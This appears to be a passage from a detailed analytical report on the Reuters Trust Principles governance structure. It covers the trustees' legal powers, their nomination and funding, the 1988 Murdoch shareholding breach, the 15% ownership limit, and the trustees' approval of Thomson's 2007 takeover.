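The Deed of Mutual Covenant is an older contract. The press associations that owned Reuters signed the first version on 9 May 1984, less than four weeks before the flotation, and the parties have replaced or restated it several times as the group has changed. The 2018 version included the associations of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The New Zealand association is no longer involved, and a later Thomson Reuters text mentions only the newspaper industries of the United Kingdom and Ireland, and of Australia.

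In the deed, Thomson Reuters, its main Reuters subsidiary and the Founders Share Company each promise the associations to use their "best endeavours" to ensure that the group complies with the Trust Principles. Lawyers generally take this phrase to mean that a party must do what it reasonably can, even at some disadvantage to itself, but does not guarantee the result. The promise covers the whole group's conduct, so it applies to many decisions that are not on the consent list.

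The companies also promise to tell the trustees about material matters that could affect the trustees' interests in relation to the Trust Principles. In return, the Founders Share Company must tell Thomson Reuters what it thinks of the group's conduct in relation to those principles.

### Consultation and meetings

Under the deed, Reuters must have an editor-in-chief and a senior business leader, and the trustees must have an opportunity to consult the board before it appoints or removes either of them. Consultation on removal matters because an owner who disliked the agency's reporting might want to dismiss its editor. The trustees would hear about this in advance and could object, but the board could still dismiss the editor without breaching the deed.

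The articles also entitle the trustees to periodic reports on the group's activities and let them raise matters of general interest with the board. The board may invite them to its meetings but does not have to. Under the Support Agreement, they also receive an unaudited summary of Reuters' finances every six months, prepared by the company's managers.

The trustees can also take a complaint to the shareholders. They have the right to demand a meeting and circulate a 5,000-word statement even when there is no takeover bid. Under Ontario law, other shareholders normally need 5% of the voting shares to demand a meeting.

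At such a meeting the trustees would normally have no votes, and Woodbridge could decide the result alone. But the trustees check how Woodbridge intends to vote on every resolution. If they thought a planned vote conflicted with Woodbridge's promise to support the Trust Principles, they could try to enforce that promise. They could also use the statement to make a dispute public, since other news organisations would probably report it. The prospect of publicity might influence the board more than the vote would.

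### "Due regard" and "to the extent possible"

The Trust Principles use absolute language. For example, the group must preserve its independence "at all times" and spare "no effort" to develop its services. The directors' duty to follow the principles is much weaker. Under the articles, directors must have "due regard" to the principles, in so far as they can observe them through the proper exercise of their powers and "in accordance with their other duties".

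Having due regard to something means giving it proper consideration. Suppose the directors want to close an expensive bureau in a country where Reuters has few customers. If they seriously consider the effect on the agency's news and still decide that closure is better for the company, they have probably complied. They would be in more difficulty if they had never discussed the principles, or had done so only as a formality.

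The reference to other duties weakens the wording further. Under Ontario law, directors must act in the best interests of the company, and if that duty conflicted with a Trust Principle, the articles would not require them to follow the principle. The 2008 draft shows that its drafters knew how to protect directors from such a conflict. Under one clause, directors who carried out the agreements between the group's two parent companies in good faith would not breach their duty to the company, but the next clause, on the Trust Principles, gave them no such protection.

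The weaker wording is defensible because directors cannot properly promise to ignore their legal duties, and a rule requiring them to preserve every news service at any cost could ruin the company that pays for it. The wording also leaves directors plenty of room to uphold the principles if they want to. Canadian courts allow them to consider the interests of customers and employees as well as shareholders, and Reuters sells its news partly on its reputation for independence. A board could reasonably conclude that protecting this reputation was in the company's interests. But the clause would be hard to enforce against a board that considered the principles and decided to give them little weight.

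The trustees have a duty to ensure "to the extent possible" that the group complies with the principles. This implies that they should use the powers described so far. If they consented to a sale of Reuters without examining the buyer, the limits of their role would not excuse them. But the duty does not let them veto a budget or instruct an editor, because what is possible depends mostly on those powers.

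### Who could sue

In 1984 Nicholas Lyell complained that the original agreement left no identifiable beneficiary who could sue. The present arrangement has several possible claimants, with different rights.

The Founders Share Company has the most legal options. As a shareholder, it can ask an Ontario court to order Thomson Reuters to comply with its articles. Other shareholders could apply for a similar order, though few would have a reason to. The Founders Share Company can also sue under the Support Agreement, in Ontario or in any other court with jurisdiction. It could enforce Woodbridge's promises too, though perhaps not in court. Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company's *Second Amended and Restated Thomson Reuters Trust Principles Support Agreement* (2016) contained an arbitration clause, which usually sends disputes to a private tribunal, but the parties replaced that agreement in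 2018.

The Founders Share Company would need a court order to stop or reverse a breach, because compensation would be of little use to it. It would struggle to show a financial loss, since its share pays no dividend and has no claim on Thomson Reuters' assets. An order would be easiest to obtain if Thomson Reuters tried to sell Reuters without consent, because the court would only have to check whether the consent certificate existed. If the claim was that the directors had paid too little regard to the principles, the court would have to examine their reasoning, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess business decisions.

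The press associations can sue on the promises in the deed, and they are the only outsiders with a contractual claim against the trustees' company, the Founders Share Company. If the trustees neglected their duties, the associations could argue that the Founders Share Company had failed to use its best endeavours. But they may have little incentive to sue. As far as Thomson Reuters knows, no shareholder except Woodbridge owns 10% or more of the company, so the associations have far less money at stake than they did as owners.

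Readers, customers and Reuters journalists are not parties to any of these agreements. They can complain to the trustees, but they would have no obvious right to sue if the trustees did nothing.

### Which decisions the trustees can stop

The table shows how these rights would apply to particular decisions. "Comment" means the trustees can write to the board or call a shareholders' meeting, but the company can go ahead without their agreement.

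| Decision | Trustees' power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of Thomson Reuters by an unapproved buyer | Block, by outvoting the buyer | They can do this alone only after a Control Notice, and only if Approved Persons own 35% or less. Woodbridge can defeat a buyer itself while it keeps its 70%. |
| Sale of Reuters, in whole or in part | Block | Transfers to wholly owned subsidiaries are exempt. |
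| Sale of another Thomson Reuters business | Comment | The sale must not include any part of Reuters. |
| Appointment or removal of the editor-in-chief | Be consulted | The board makes the final decision. |
| Budget cuts at Reuters | Comment | They could sue if Reuters received worse terms than other units, or if the group kept the LSEG fees. |
| Launch of a Reuters product | Comment | They could block a material acquisition needed for the launch. |
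| Launch of a rival news service by another unit | Be consulted if the rules are unclear | They could sue if the service broke the promise that only Reuters would run one. |
| Changes to the LSEG news contract | Block some changes | Their consent covers a lower fee, significant unpaid costs and terms on the Trust Principles. |
| Any other customer contract | Comment | They could block it if it amounted to a transfer of part of Reuters. |

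## Who the trustees are and what they can find out

The Reuters Founders Share Company has no shareholders. Its only members are the trustees, who each promise to pay up to £10 if it fails, so nobody can acquire the Founders Share by buying the company that owns it. The December 1997 version of its *Memorandum of Association* also bars the company from disposing of the share.

### The nomination committee

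A nomination committee proposes new trustees, and the existing trustees decide whether to accept them. By Thomson Reuters' account, and counting one seat for each press association in the current deed, the committee has eleven members:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Chair of the trustees, who also chairs the committee | The trustees |
| Deputy chair of the trustees | The trustees |
| Three other trustees | The chair |
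| Two outsiders | The chair, after consulting the European Court of Human Rights |
| One company representative | The Thomson Reuters board |
| Three press representatives | PA Media Group, the News Media Association and Australian Associated Press, one each |

The two outsiders help check whether candidates are suitable. They have historically been judges of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments and has no stake in a news company. The 1997 rules were stricter, requiring both to be acceptable to the European Commission on Human Rights. The company's website still lists two seats for Thomson Reuters, but its 2025 annual report says it currently has one.

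New Zealand no longer has a seat among the trustees. Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021) records that the New Zealand Press Association wound down its business in 2012 and that its last representative resigned in 2020. The trustees then decided that the references to the association were obsolete.

The chair holds or fills six of the eleven seats, so the trustees come close to choosing their own successors. This keeps the company from packing the board, but it also means outsiders could do little if the board became too compliant.

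The press associations used to have much more influence. They had nominated at least seven of the twelve trustees in office in December 1997, including Lord Rothermere of the Daily Mail. The rules adopted that month gave the job of nominating trustees to the committee. They required a trustee to be "of high standing", to subscribe to the Trust Principles and not to be a director or employee of the Reuters group. At least two trustees had to live in Britain, and at least two in countries where English was not the national language.

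Each new trustee signs an undertaking to use their votes to ensure that the group "generally" observes the Trust Principles, and to admit anyone the committee has properly nominated. In the 1997 version, trustees also promised not to change the nomination rules without the consent of the parties to whom they gave the undertaking. Reuters was one of those parties, so it could block the trustees from changing the rules, though it could not change them itself.

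### The present board

There must be between 14 and 18 trustees, and in March 2026 there were 15. The chair is Stephen Toope, an international lawyer and former head of the University of Cambridge, who now runs the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. He succeeded Kim Williams, an Australian media executive, at the end of 2025, when Anne Bouverot became deputy chair, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

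Two other trustees joined recently. Aidan Eyakuze, who came from a Tanzanian civic organisation, filled the vacancy left by the previous deputy chair, Ory Okolloh, at the end of 2024, according to Thomson Reuters (2025). Emma Cowdroy, chief executive of Australian Associated Press, joined in October 2025. She had signed the 2021 deed on behalf of her employer, which could use it to sue the Founders Share Company, where she is now a trustee.

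The rest come from many fields. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* lists a former editor of the Chicago Tribune, a former US trade representative, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund and the former chief executive of Allianz in Poland. Two have worked on AI policy. Bouverot led the preparations for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and Tim Gardam set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on the effects of AI.

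Trustees now serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years. In 1997 the terms were five years, with retirement at 75, and by 2013 service was limited to 15 years. Trustees can now serve slightly longer than nine years, because a term ends on the 31 December after its third anniversary. This is probably why Williams, who joined on 1 January 2016, served ten years.

Shorter terms give trustees less time to become attached to the managers they oversee, but the board also loses experience faster. Eight of the 15 trustees have joined since the end of 2023. The longest-serving, Linda Robinson, joined on 31 December 2018 (Companies House, the official British register, *Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company Limited*), so none of the present trustees was in office when the board agreed to the changes of October 2018. In a dispute over what the company promised then, they would have to rely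 on the documents and on other people's memories.

### How the trustees reach a decision

The 1997 articles of the Founders Share Company set out how the trustees would decide to use the share. The company has since amended its articles, so some of these rules may have changed.

A trustee who learned that somebody might be seeking 30% of the votes had to tell the others and call a meeting without delay. Two trustees were enough for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present could then issue a Control Notice. A trustee with a financial interest in the bid lost their vote only if all the other trustees present agreed that the interest was material.

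A majority also decided other questions, and the chair had no casting vote. If the same rule applies to consents today, a tied vote is a refusal, because Thomson Reuters cannot go ahead without a resolution in favour. The trustees could decide without meeting, but only if all of them signed.

A minority of trustees could overrule the rest on some decisions. If shareholders were about to vote on changing the share's rights, any two trustees could require the Founders Share Company to vote against the change. On a proposal to change the company's purpose or articles, or to wind it up, each trustee who voted against received one vote more than all the votes in favour, so a single opponent could defeat it. The same rule protected a trustee from dismissal if one colleague voted against it.

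These rules make it much easier to keep the share than to give it up. A company that wanted to weaken the share would have to persuade nearly all the trustees, and to remove an awkward trustee it would need every other trustee to agree.

### How they learn of a threat

The trustees meet at least twice a year to receive reports and question senior managers. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who became chairman in 2013, described the routine in The Baron's *Principles and power*. One meeting was in London and the other in New York. He also met the chief executive, the editor-in-chief and others three or four times a year. Between meetings he sometimes wrote to his fellow trustees, and they received a set of press articles once or twice a month.

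The company also has specific duties to inform the trustees, which are most useful against an outside buyer. Under the 2021 deed, Thomson Reuters must promptly pass on the details of any holding of 5% or more that it learns of through a public filing or formal notice. The trustees should therefore know about a buyer that discloses its stake long before it reaches 15%, the level at which the trustees gain votes. They can also demand a copy of the company's register of shareholdings at any time.

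The trustees depend much more on managers to learn about threats from inside the company. Thomson Reuters must notify them of anything that, in the company's own opinion, "would or might" breach the Trust Principles, so managers who saw nothing wrong with a decision would have no duty to report it. The secret government subsidy of the 1960s shows the weakness of this rule, because the people who arranged the money would also have been responsible for disclosing it.

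The press associations have the same duty to notify the trustees, so the trustees have a second source. But the associations are outside the company and would probably learn of a problem only once customers or journalists were already talking about it.

Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018) reports that procedures exist to alert the trustees rapidly to any "perceived external or internal threat" that might require them to act. It does not explain who alerts them or what counts as a threat. If only senior managers could do so, the procedures would add little to the duties in the deed.

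Visits to Reuters offices are the trustees' best opportunity to hear from people who do not run the company. The trustees are encouraged to travel and meet staff as well as managers, and Ellemann-Jensen said they took up questions raised on these trips. But they send their visit reports to senior management as well as to each other. A journalist might therefore hesitate to complain about an executive unless the trustee agreed to leave the conversation out of the report.

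The deed gives the trustees no right to inspect internal documents or interview employees. They can ask to do so, and a refusal would look bad, but they cannot investigate as a regulator can.

### Money, staff and lawyers

Thomson Reuters pays for the trustees. Under the 2021 deed, it must pay on demand whatever the Founders Share Company certifies that it needs. This covers travel, fees, administration and the cost of enforcing the Trust Principles, including in court. Thomson Reuters must also provide the trustees with liability insurance similar to what its own directors have.

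The trustees therefore have no fixed budget for the company to cut. The company also cannot withhold a payment because it believes the trustees owe it money. On paper, the trustees could hire lawyers to sue Thomson Reuters and charge the company for the legal fees.

The weak point in this arrangement is that the trustees get money only when they ask for it. The deed lets the Founders Share Company keep about £50,000 in the bank, and Thomson Reuters can reclaim any other payment that the trustees have not spent within 30 days. If Thomson Reuters refused to pay during a dispute, £50,000 would cover little of the cost of a major lawsuit. The trustees would have a strong claim to the rest, and each of them can enforce the deed personally, but they might have to sue for that money before they could afford to take the original dispute to court.

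All the trustees can now receive fees. Under the 1997 articles, the chairman received £20,000 a year and the others only their expenses. The chair decides the other trustees' fees, taking into account the nomination committee's recommendation, and must consult the chief executive or other senior executives of Thomson Reuters. The executives have no veto, but consulting them is awkward because the trustees may one day have to refuse them something.

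The deed provides for a company secretary and administrative help, but not for analysts or investigators. Until 2009 successive chairmen were also registered as company secretary. Six other people have held the post since 2015, none for much more than three years. The deed allows Thomson Reuters to designate someone to provide secretarial services, and anyone who sends the trustees a formal notice under the deed must send that person a copy at the same time. So if a press association gave notice that Thomson Reuters was breaching the Trust Principles, the person Thomson Reuters had designated would receive it as soon as the trustees did.

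The trustees have had their own lawyer, which matters because the company's lawyers work for the company. Steven Turnbull advised them for more than ten years, including during the 2008 takeover, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles guardians add merger lawyer to board* (2013). He joined the trustees' board after retiring from his law firm in 2013, serving until the end of 2023.

### How chairmen describe the job

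Ellemann-Jensen gave the fullest account of the role in his 2013 interview with Barry May, a former Reuters editor, for The Baron. May asked about the trustees' duty to uphold the Trust Principles only "to the extent possible", which he thought sounded like a get-out clause. Ellemann-Jensen called it "a cover my arse clause", but said it reflected reality. The group then had 60,000 employees, and the trustees could not act as an ombudsman investigating every part of it. They were also not a court that ruled on particular cases.

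The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) reports a similar point he made a year later to a society of former Reuters staff. He said the trustees did not judge complaints and lacked the powers to get "strong and tough" with management. When managers disappeared after the takeover, the trustees had to "live with the management that the owners produce". He thought their strength lay in promoting attitudes, for example by arguing at almost every meeting that the company should treat news as an asset instead of a cost.

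His one example of a success was that the trustees had insisted on keeping editorial leaders close to the chief executive in the hierarchy. This is plausible, but he is the only source for it, and the company may have had its own reasons for the arrangement.

He was more forceful about ownership. He cited Rupert Murdoch's holding as a case where the share had worked, and he defended the trustees' acceptance of Thomson. He would recommend using the share to block any attempt by the Thomson family to sell the Reuters newsroom. He answered doubts about the trustees' powers by saying that "if necessary we'll find a way to use them." He was probably too confident about the legal position, since the trustees gained their explicit right to refuse a sale of the newsroom only in 2018.

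His successor, Williams, emphasized working with the company more. In the trustees' 2018 pamphlet he described their task as doing everything possible "in cooperation with the Thomson Reuters Board itself". According to the same pamphlet, the legal framework works because of the "high degree of trust" between the trustees and management, and above all between management and the chair.

### The price of good relations

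There is a good case for this approach. The trustees meet only a few times a year and have no investigators, so they depend on managers to tell them about problems while there is still time to act. Managers are more likely to do that if they expect a private conversation rather than a public fight. Good relations may also allow the trustees to influence decisions they cannot veto, such as where the editor-in-chief sits in the hierarchy. David Schlesinger, Reuters' editor-in-chief in 2009, wrote in *Thomson Reuters' share structure* that the trustees took "a vigorous and active interest" in the company and in editorial matters, and that this had increased around the time of the merger. He worked for the company they oversaw, but he was also well placed to see how involved they were.

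The trustees would find it hard to refuse management, because they would be opposing people they know well and depend on for information. Much of that burden would fall on the chair, who has the closest contact with management and could expect to be told less in confidence after falling out with the chief executive. Outsiders cannot easily judge how firm the trustees are, because private persuasion leaves little public evidence.

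The trustees' reliance on managers for information matters less when the threat is an unwelcome bidder, because the managers will often want the trustees' help and the bidder's filings will provide much of the information anyway. It matters more when the managers themselves want to do something that conflicts with the Trust Principles, because they have a reason to say little about it and the trustees have few other ways to find out. The safeguards against dismissal do not help with this, since they protect a trustee who already knows enough to object.

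## Enforcing the 15% limit, 1984 to 2007

Reuters had a large outside shareholder within days of the flotation. In June 1984 the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund, announced that it held 36.5m B shares, about 12.5% of that class. Nobody could hold more than 15% of either class, so the fund could buy only about 7m more. Nigel Judah, Reuters' finance director, welcomed the investment and said he was told that the buyers "understand very well the limitations on the size of the holdings", according to the New Zealand Press Association report *Suspected buyer is prince*. The fund told Reuters that it saw the shares as a long-term investment, and nothing suggests it wanted to exceed the limit.

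### The story about Murdoch

The trustees' one well-known enforcement of the limit was against Rupert Murdoch, who was both an owner and a director of Reuters. According to Ellemann-Jensen's 2013 interview with The Baron, Murdoch had built up a stake of more than 15%, and "they" reminded him of the Founders Share and suggested that he sell the excess. They told him that if he refused, they would sell it for him, perhaps at a worse price. Ellemann-Jensen said Murdoch then sold the shares.

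Ellemann-Jensen had heard this from Pehr Gyllenhammar, his predecessor as chairman of the trustees. Gyllenhammar was well placed to know, because he was a director of Reuters from 1984 to 1997 and became chairman of the trustees in 1999, according to Reuters. But Ellemann-Jensen became a trustee only in 2001, so he was repeating someone else's memory of events from long before then.

The interview places the episode "at the time of the flotation", which is hard to reconcile with other evidence about Murdoch's stake. Shortly before the flotation, Robertson and Chancellor valued his holding at £114 million in a company worth about £1 billion, or roughly 11%. Time reported that he sold nothing when the company listed. Donald Read's authorised history would be the natural place to check, but according to The Baron's *the core element that gives Reuters an edge*, its account of the company stops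 at the flotation.

Newspaper and trade reports from four years later fit the story much better.

### The Australian shares

In February 1987 Murdoch's News Corporation took over the Herald and Weekly Times, Australia's biggest newspaper group. According to Chadwick (1987), in *Controlling the News*, this left News Corp and its rival Fairfax with 47% each of Australian Associated Press (AAP), the news agency that had part-owned Reuters before the flotation. AAP's holding company still had 13.9m Reuters A shares, about 13% of the class. Chadwick thought Murdoch was "arguably the dominant voice" at Reuters even before this purchase.

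By December 1987 News Corp was reportedly trying to buy Fairfax's stake in AAP as well, which would have given Murdoch control of three of the 16 Reuters board seats instead of one (Los Angeles Times, *Murdoch Bid for Australia Press Agency Stirs Critics*). The Trade Practices Commission, Australia's competition regulator, obtained an injunction against the plan, and a federal court upheld the injunction later that month (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

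In late May 1988 Reuters bought the disputed stake itself. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), it paid $59.4 million for 48.8% of AAP's holding company, nearly all of it from Fairfax and the rest from West Australian Newspapers. Both sellers had originally agreed to sell to News Corp. Tech Monitor gave the price as £31.6 million and said Reuters was "helping Rupert Murdoch out". It reported that News Corp had acquired 97% of the holding company, which put Murdoch in breach of the 15% rule on A shares. The purchase brought him back to just under 15%, and Reuters would in effect cancel the 6.8m A shares that its new stake represented.

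The two reports differ on whether News Corp ever owned the stake or had only agreed to buy it. To explain the change of buyer, the Los Angeles Times mentioned only that the competition regulator had said it would investigate the sale to News Corp, while Tech Monitor mentioned only the 15% rule. Both obstacles were probably real. The regulator might have stopped Murdoch even without the Founders Share, so the outcome can't be credited to the trustees alone. But the regulator was concerned with Australia's news market, and the limit on Reuters shares would still have applied if the regulator had cleared the deal.

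### How far over the limit he was

Neither report gives the size of Murdoch's total holding. Reuters had 97.3m A shares in 1989, so it probably had about 104m before the cancellation. At that total, AAP's 13.9m shares were not enough to break the limit on their own. Murdoch must have crossed it by adding A shares he held elsewhere, presumably through the London publishers' association.

Tech Monitor reported that he ended up just under 15% of the A shares. Three months later, the Los Angeles Times put News Corp at 9.5% of the A shares and 3.2% of the B shares. Adding back the 6.8m shares gives two estimates of the breach:

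| | Using the August 1988 figure | Using Tech Monitor's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A shares after Reuters' purchase | 9.2m | 14.6m |
| A shares before it | 16.0m | 21.4m |
| Share of the A class before it | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| Share of all votes before it | about 10% | about 13% |

Both estimates assume that Murdoch did not trade any other Reuters shares between May and August. Under either estimate, he broke the limit on a single class of shares while holding less than 15% of the votes in the whole company. He was far from able to take control of Reuters, but the newspaper groups relied on the A shares to defeat a bidder.

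### What the company formally did

No report of the time describes a formal order to sell, or a meeting at which Murdoch lost votes. The trustees may well have made the threat that Ellemann-Jensen described, but Reuters ended the breach by buying shares with its own money. It paid about 466p for each A share that the stake represented, more than twice the flotation price of 196p.

Reuters was one of very few possible buyers, because an owner could not sell A shares to outsiders unless the other A shareholders allowed them to be converted into B shares. If Reuters had forced a sale, it would have had to find a buyer among the same newspaper groups, some of which were already near the limit or short of money. Buying the stake itself was quicker and avoided a public fight.

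The Reuters board had the power to force a sale, according to a 2017 booklet by Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. The trustees' role was to refuse to relax the limit. So "they" in Ellemann-Jensen's story could mean the trustees, the directors or both.

The directors were in an awkward position because Murdoch was on the board, as was his great rival Robert Maxwell, the owner of the Mirror newspapers. The Baron's *Obituary* (2021) of Sir Christopher Hogg, who chaired the company from the mid-1980s, describes lively board meetings at which Hogg had to keep the two men in order. Maxwell had no reason to let Murdoch take a larger share of Reuters, and their rivalry may have helped the limit as much as any legal power did. Without it, the board might have been slower to act against a colleague.

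In August 1988 Murdoch's spokesman announced that Murdoch would sell another 4% of Reuters to help pay for his $3 billion purchase of Triangle Publications, the American publisher of TV Guide. Reuters executives told the Los Angeles Times that the news surprised them, so the trustees had probably not asked for the sale. Ellemann-Jensen's version may have merged this sale with the events of May, when the money went to Fairfax and West Australian Newspapers.

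The evidence therefore supports a breach in 1988 that was soon corrected, possibly after a threat, but not a formal use of the trustees' powers.

### "Absolute refusal"

In the 2017 booklet, the trustees also credit their "absolute refusal to relax the 15% limit" with defeating "attacks on Reuters independence" after the flotation. They do not date the attacks or name the attackers.

Murdoch's Australian purchase is the most likely case of a refused exception, because News Corp had agreed a deal that it could complete only with one. But none of the reports from 1987 or 1988 mentions a request to the trustees. Lord McGregor, who became their chairman in 1987, would have handled any request. When he died, Peter Job, the chief executive, called him "tireless" in defending Reuters' impartiality, according to Reuters (1997), but this isn't evidence that he refused a particular request.

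The booklet's plural, "attacks", is harder to explain. Maxwell is the other obvious candidate, but there is no report that he exceeded the limit or tried to. Someone may also have sounded out the trustees in private and given up when they refused. That would be a real success for the limit, but outsiders would never hear of it. Since the trustees were describing their own achievements, a claim this vague deserves only modest weight.

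Two reorganisations provide firmer evidence that the limit was not negotiable. When Reuters abolished the A shares in 1989, it could have argued that the limit hindered the acquisitions and foreign listings it wanted, but it kept the limit, as Tech Monitor and WatersTechnology reported. The change did make the limit less strict for someone in Murdoch's position. With only one class of share, the 26m to 31m shares he probably held before Reuters' purchase in 1988 would have been 6% to 8% of the total, about half the limit.

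Early in 1998 Reuters put a new parent company, Reuters Group PLC, above the old one. If the rules had applied only to the old company, anybody could have bought the new parent and controlled Reuters through it. The new parent would also have broken the old limit by owning all the old company's shares. The trustees presumably had to agree to the plan, and the new parent issued its own Founders Share. According to Thomson Reuters, Hogg addressed his letter to investors that March to the holders of the ordinary shares and "the Founders Share".

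### Why an absence of bids proves little

No one made a public bid for Reuters between the flotation and 2007. The limit may have deterred bidders, or nobody may have wanted to buy the company. The more likely a bid would have been without the limit, the stronger the evidence that the limit deterred bidders.

Suppose there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, somebody would have made a hostile bid in those years. If the limit deterred everyone, the absence of a bid was certain. If it deterred no one, there was still a 60% chance of no bid. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the limit worked at about 62%, a small change from 50%. If a bid had been 90% likely without the limit, the figure would be 91%. If a bid had been only 10% likely, it would be 53%, and the absence of a bid would be very weak evidence that the limit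 worked.

It matters how many companies wanted Reuters and could afford it. Its profits grew from £55 million in 1985 to £180 million in 1989, according to *The Power of News*, a London Review of Books review of Read's history. Read thought these profits protected the agency's independence. A fast-growing company is expensive to buy, and its shareholders have less reason to sell.

That explanation no longer held in the early 2000s, when Reuters lost customers to competitors such as Bloomberg and cut thousands of jobs. Its shares fell to 148p, which valued the company at under ten times its expected 2003 earnings. If Reuters still had roughly the 1.4 billion shares it had in 1998, a buyer would have needed only about £2.1 billion before any premium. This period is the best natural test of the limit, because Reuters was cheap, widely known and in trouble.

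Tom Glocer, the chief executive, declined to comment on what the Mail & Guardian called "persistent speculation" that Bloomberg or Thomson was planning a bid. Takeover rumours had helped to raise the share price before, according to WatersTechnology's *Floating Rumours Focus Attention On Reuters Share Price*. If investors had thought the limit made a takeover impossible, those rumours should have had no effect. But that week's rumours also included plans to float parts of the business, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from hopes of a bid.

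Bidders had other reasons to stay away. Private Debt Investor's *Is Reuters a buyout target?* concluded that the fall in the share price had made a buyout possible in theory, but that bidders would still struggle to make one financially viable. In *Breaking News*, a 2003 book about the company's decline, the former Reuters journalists Brian Mooney and Barry Simpson saw few potential bidders and named only Thomson and Pearson, the owner of the Financial Times.

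Mooney and Simpson also thought the limit was weaker than it looked. According to The Baron's *The book that foretold Thomson's takeover of Reuters*, they wrote that the company had always "flaunted" the golden share as a barrier, but that Gyllenhammar, by then chairman of the trustees, had made clear that a reputable bidder committed to the agency's editorial independence could get past it. If that is right, the limit was no longer a reason for a company like Thomson to stay away in 2003. It could still have put off a buyer with a bad reputation, or one who did not want to negotiate with the trustees.

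In a letter quoted in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), David Ure, a former executive director who sat on the board in the 1990s, compared the trustees' powers to nuclear weapons, which are "best left implicit or potential". He thought a well-run, growing business protected the agency's values much better. The comparison also fits in a way he may not have intended, because a deterrent depends on others believing that its owner would use it, and Gyllenhammar had publicly described the kind of buyer he would not use the trustees' powers against.

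The limit would have deterred a buyer who would have run the company better as well as one who would have damaged the news, and this drawback is just as hard to see. By 2003 Reuters was in the kind of trouble that Geoffrey Musson of the pension funds had worried about in 1984.

On 4 May 2007, Reuters confirmed that a third party had made a preliminary approach. In its *Statement Regarding Share Price Movement* (2007), it warned that an offer might not receive the "necessary approvals, including those required under Reuters constitution". The bidder, Thomson, had gone to the board rather than straight to the shareholders, and it now had to persuade the trustees to waive the 15% limit, which they say they had always refused to do.

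## The Thomson takeover and later consents

The trustees gave way eleven days later. On 15 May 2007 the boards of Thomson and Reuters announced that they had agreed to combine, and the Founders Share Company declared its support the same morning. Woodbridge would own about 53% of the merged group. The trustees had a duty to uphold the first Trust Principle, under which Reuters must never pass into the hands of a single interest.

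### The offer

Reuters shareholders would receive 352.5p in cash and 0.16 of a share in a new British parent company for each share they held, according to Thomson Corporation (2007). The offer was worth about 705p a share at Thomson's share price before news of the approach, or 43% more than Reuters' last closing price. Thomson's shares had slipped by the day of the announcement, so the offer was then worth 691p a share. This valued Reuters at about £8.7 billion, roughly half of it in cash.

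Woodbridge controlled about 70% of Thomson but would have a smaller share of the merged group, because Reuters shareholders were taking part of the price in new shares. Those shares would give them 24% of the group, and other Thomson shareholders would have 23%. Woodbridge would also choose the chairman and have four of the 15 board seats. Five seats would go to existing Reuters directors, and another to Tom Glocer, who would run the group.

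The trustees could have stopped the deal. They could refuse to waive the 15% limit, and once somebody sought 30%, they could cast enough votes to defeat any resolution. Thomson needed Reuters' shareholders to pass several resolutions, and it needed the trustees' company to join the scheme of arrangement, the court-supervised procedure that would transfer the shares. A week before the agreement, the two boards called the trustees' support a "non-waivable pre-condition", according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson and Reuters in discussions to form global leader* (2007). Niall FitzGerald, the chairman of Reuters, told investors that the deal would not have gone ahead without the trustees' support.

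Refusing the takeover would have cost shareholders about £2.7 billion. The offer implied a price of about 493p before the approach, so they stood to gain about 212p a share. The Founders Share paid nothing either way, so the trustees had no financial interest in the sale, as the designers of 1984 had intended. In 2007 the trustees could not be accused of selling out for the money, but they had to decide whether to deny shareholders that gain to preserve an ownership rule the shareholders had never asked for.

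### Why the trustees agreed

Pehr Gyllenhammar, the trustees' chairman, said at the time that the commitments from Thomson and Woodbridge would protect the Trust Principles. After the takeover, the Financial Times quoted him as saying, "The future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles." According to The Baron, he justified the decision by pointing to the company's poor finances and argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to continue on its own.

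Ellemann-Jensen, then one of the other trustees, based his argument on the fifth Trust Principle. In his 2013 interview with The Baron, he took it to mean that Reuters should devote enough resources to keeping its leading position in news, and he said Reuters no longer had those resources. He had seen the decline as a new trustee. French Impressionist paintings hung on the board floor at his first meeting and were gone by his second, and by the third the company had sold the building.

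Gyllenhammar allowed that the trustees might sometimes have to put the principles aside, whereas Ellemann-Jensen held that they never did, because they were choosing between two principles that conflicted. Ellemann-Jensen's version is easier to defend in public, but the wording of the principles gives it little support. The fifth principle requires the company to spare no effort in developing its services and does not mention ownership, while the first says the company shall "at no time" pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. Ellemann-Jensen also conceded that the trustees had perhaps left the fifth principle "a little aside" until the offer gave it a special meaning, which makes his argument sound like one they found when they needed it.

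The trustees had some legal discretion because their duty was only to act "generally" in accordance with the principles. They could reasonably accept a breach of one principle if they honestly believed that refusing would harm the others more.

The trustees also placed great weight on who the buyer was. According to their later account, published by Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, the Thomson family had been a major newspaper publisher in Britain and North America and was known for letting its businesses speak independently. Woodbridge told the trustees that the principles more or less codified the way it already worked. Ellemann-Jensen was impressed by the people he met. But a good impression of one generation of a family is weak evidence about the next, so the written promises mattered more.

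### The unions' question

On 14 May, unions representing Reuters staff in Britain, the United States and Canada wrote to the trustees to challenge the exemption from the 15% limit. They asked, "why should anyone in the future pay attention to the remaining trust principles?" The letter is in Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won't hurt journalism* (2007), which also reports that the speed of the trustees' decision had upset some employees. Press Gazette reports that the unions singled out the family's 53% stake and contrasted it with the rule on control by any one interest.

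They may have written too late. The day before the letter, the Independent newspaper reported that the trustees were ready to proceed, citing a banker close to them, and Los Angeles Times' *Reuters trust said to back sale* (2007) carried the report. The trustees may still have had longer than the eleven public days to consider the deal, since FitzGerald said both boards had been working on it for some time. Ellemann-Jensen described "very, very careful consideration" and said Gyllenhammar had spent a lot of time on it.

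Years later, a young journalist in Beijing asked Ellemann-Jensen, as the unions had, how anyone could be sure that the trustees would not break the principle again after breaking it once. He called it "a damned good question" and answered by citing the fifth principle.

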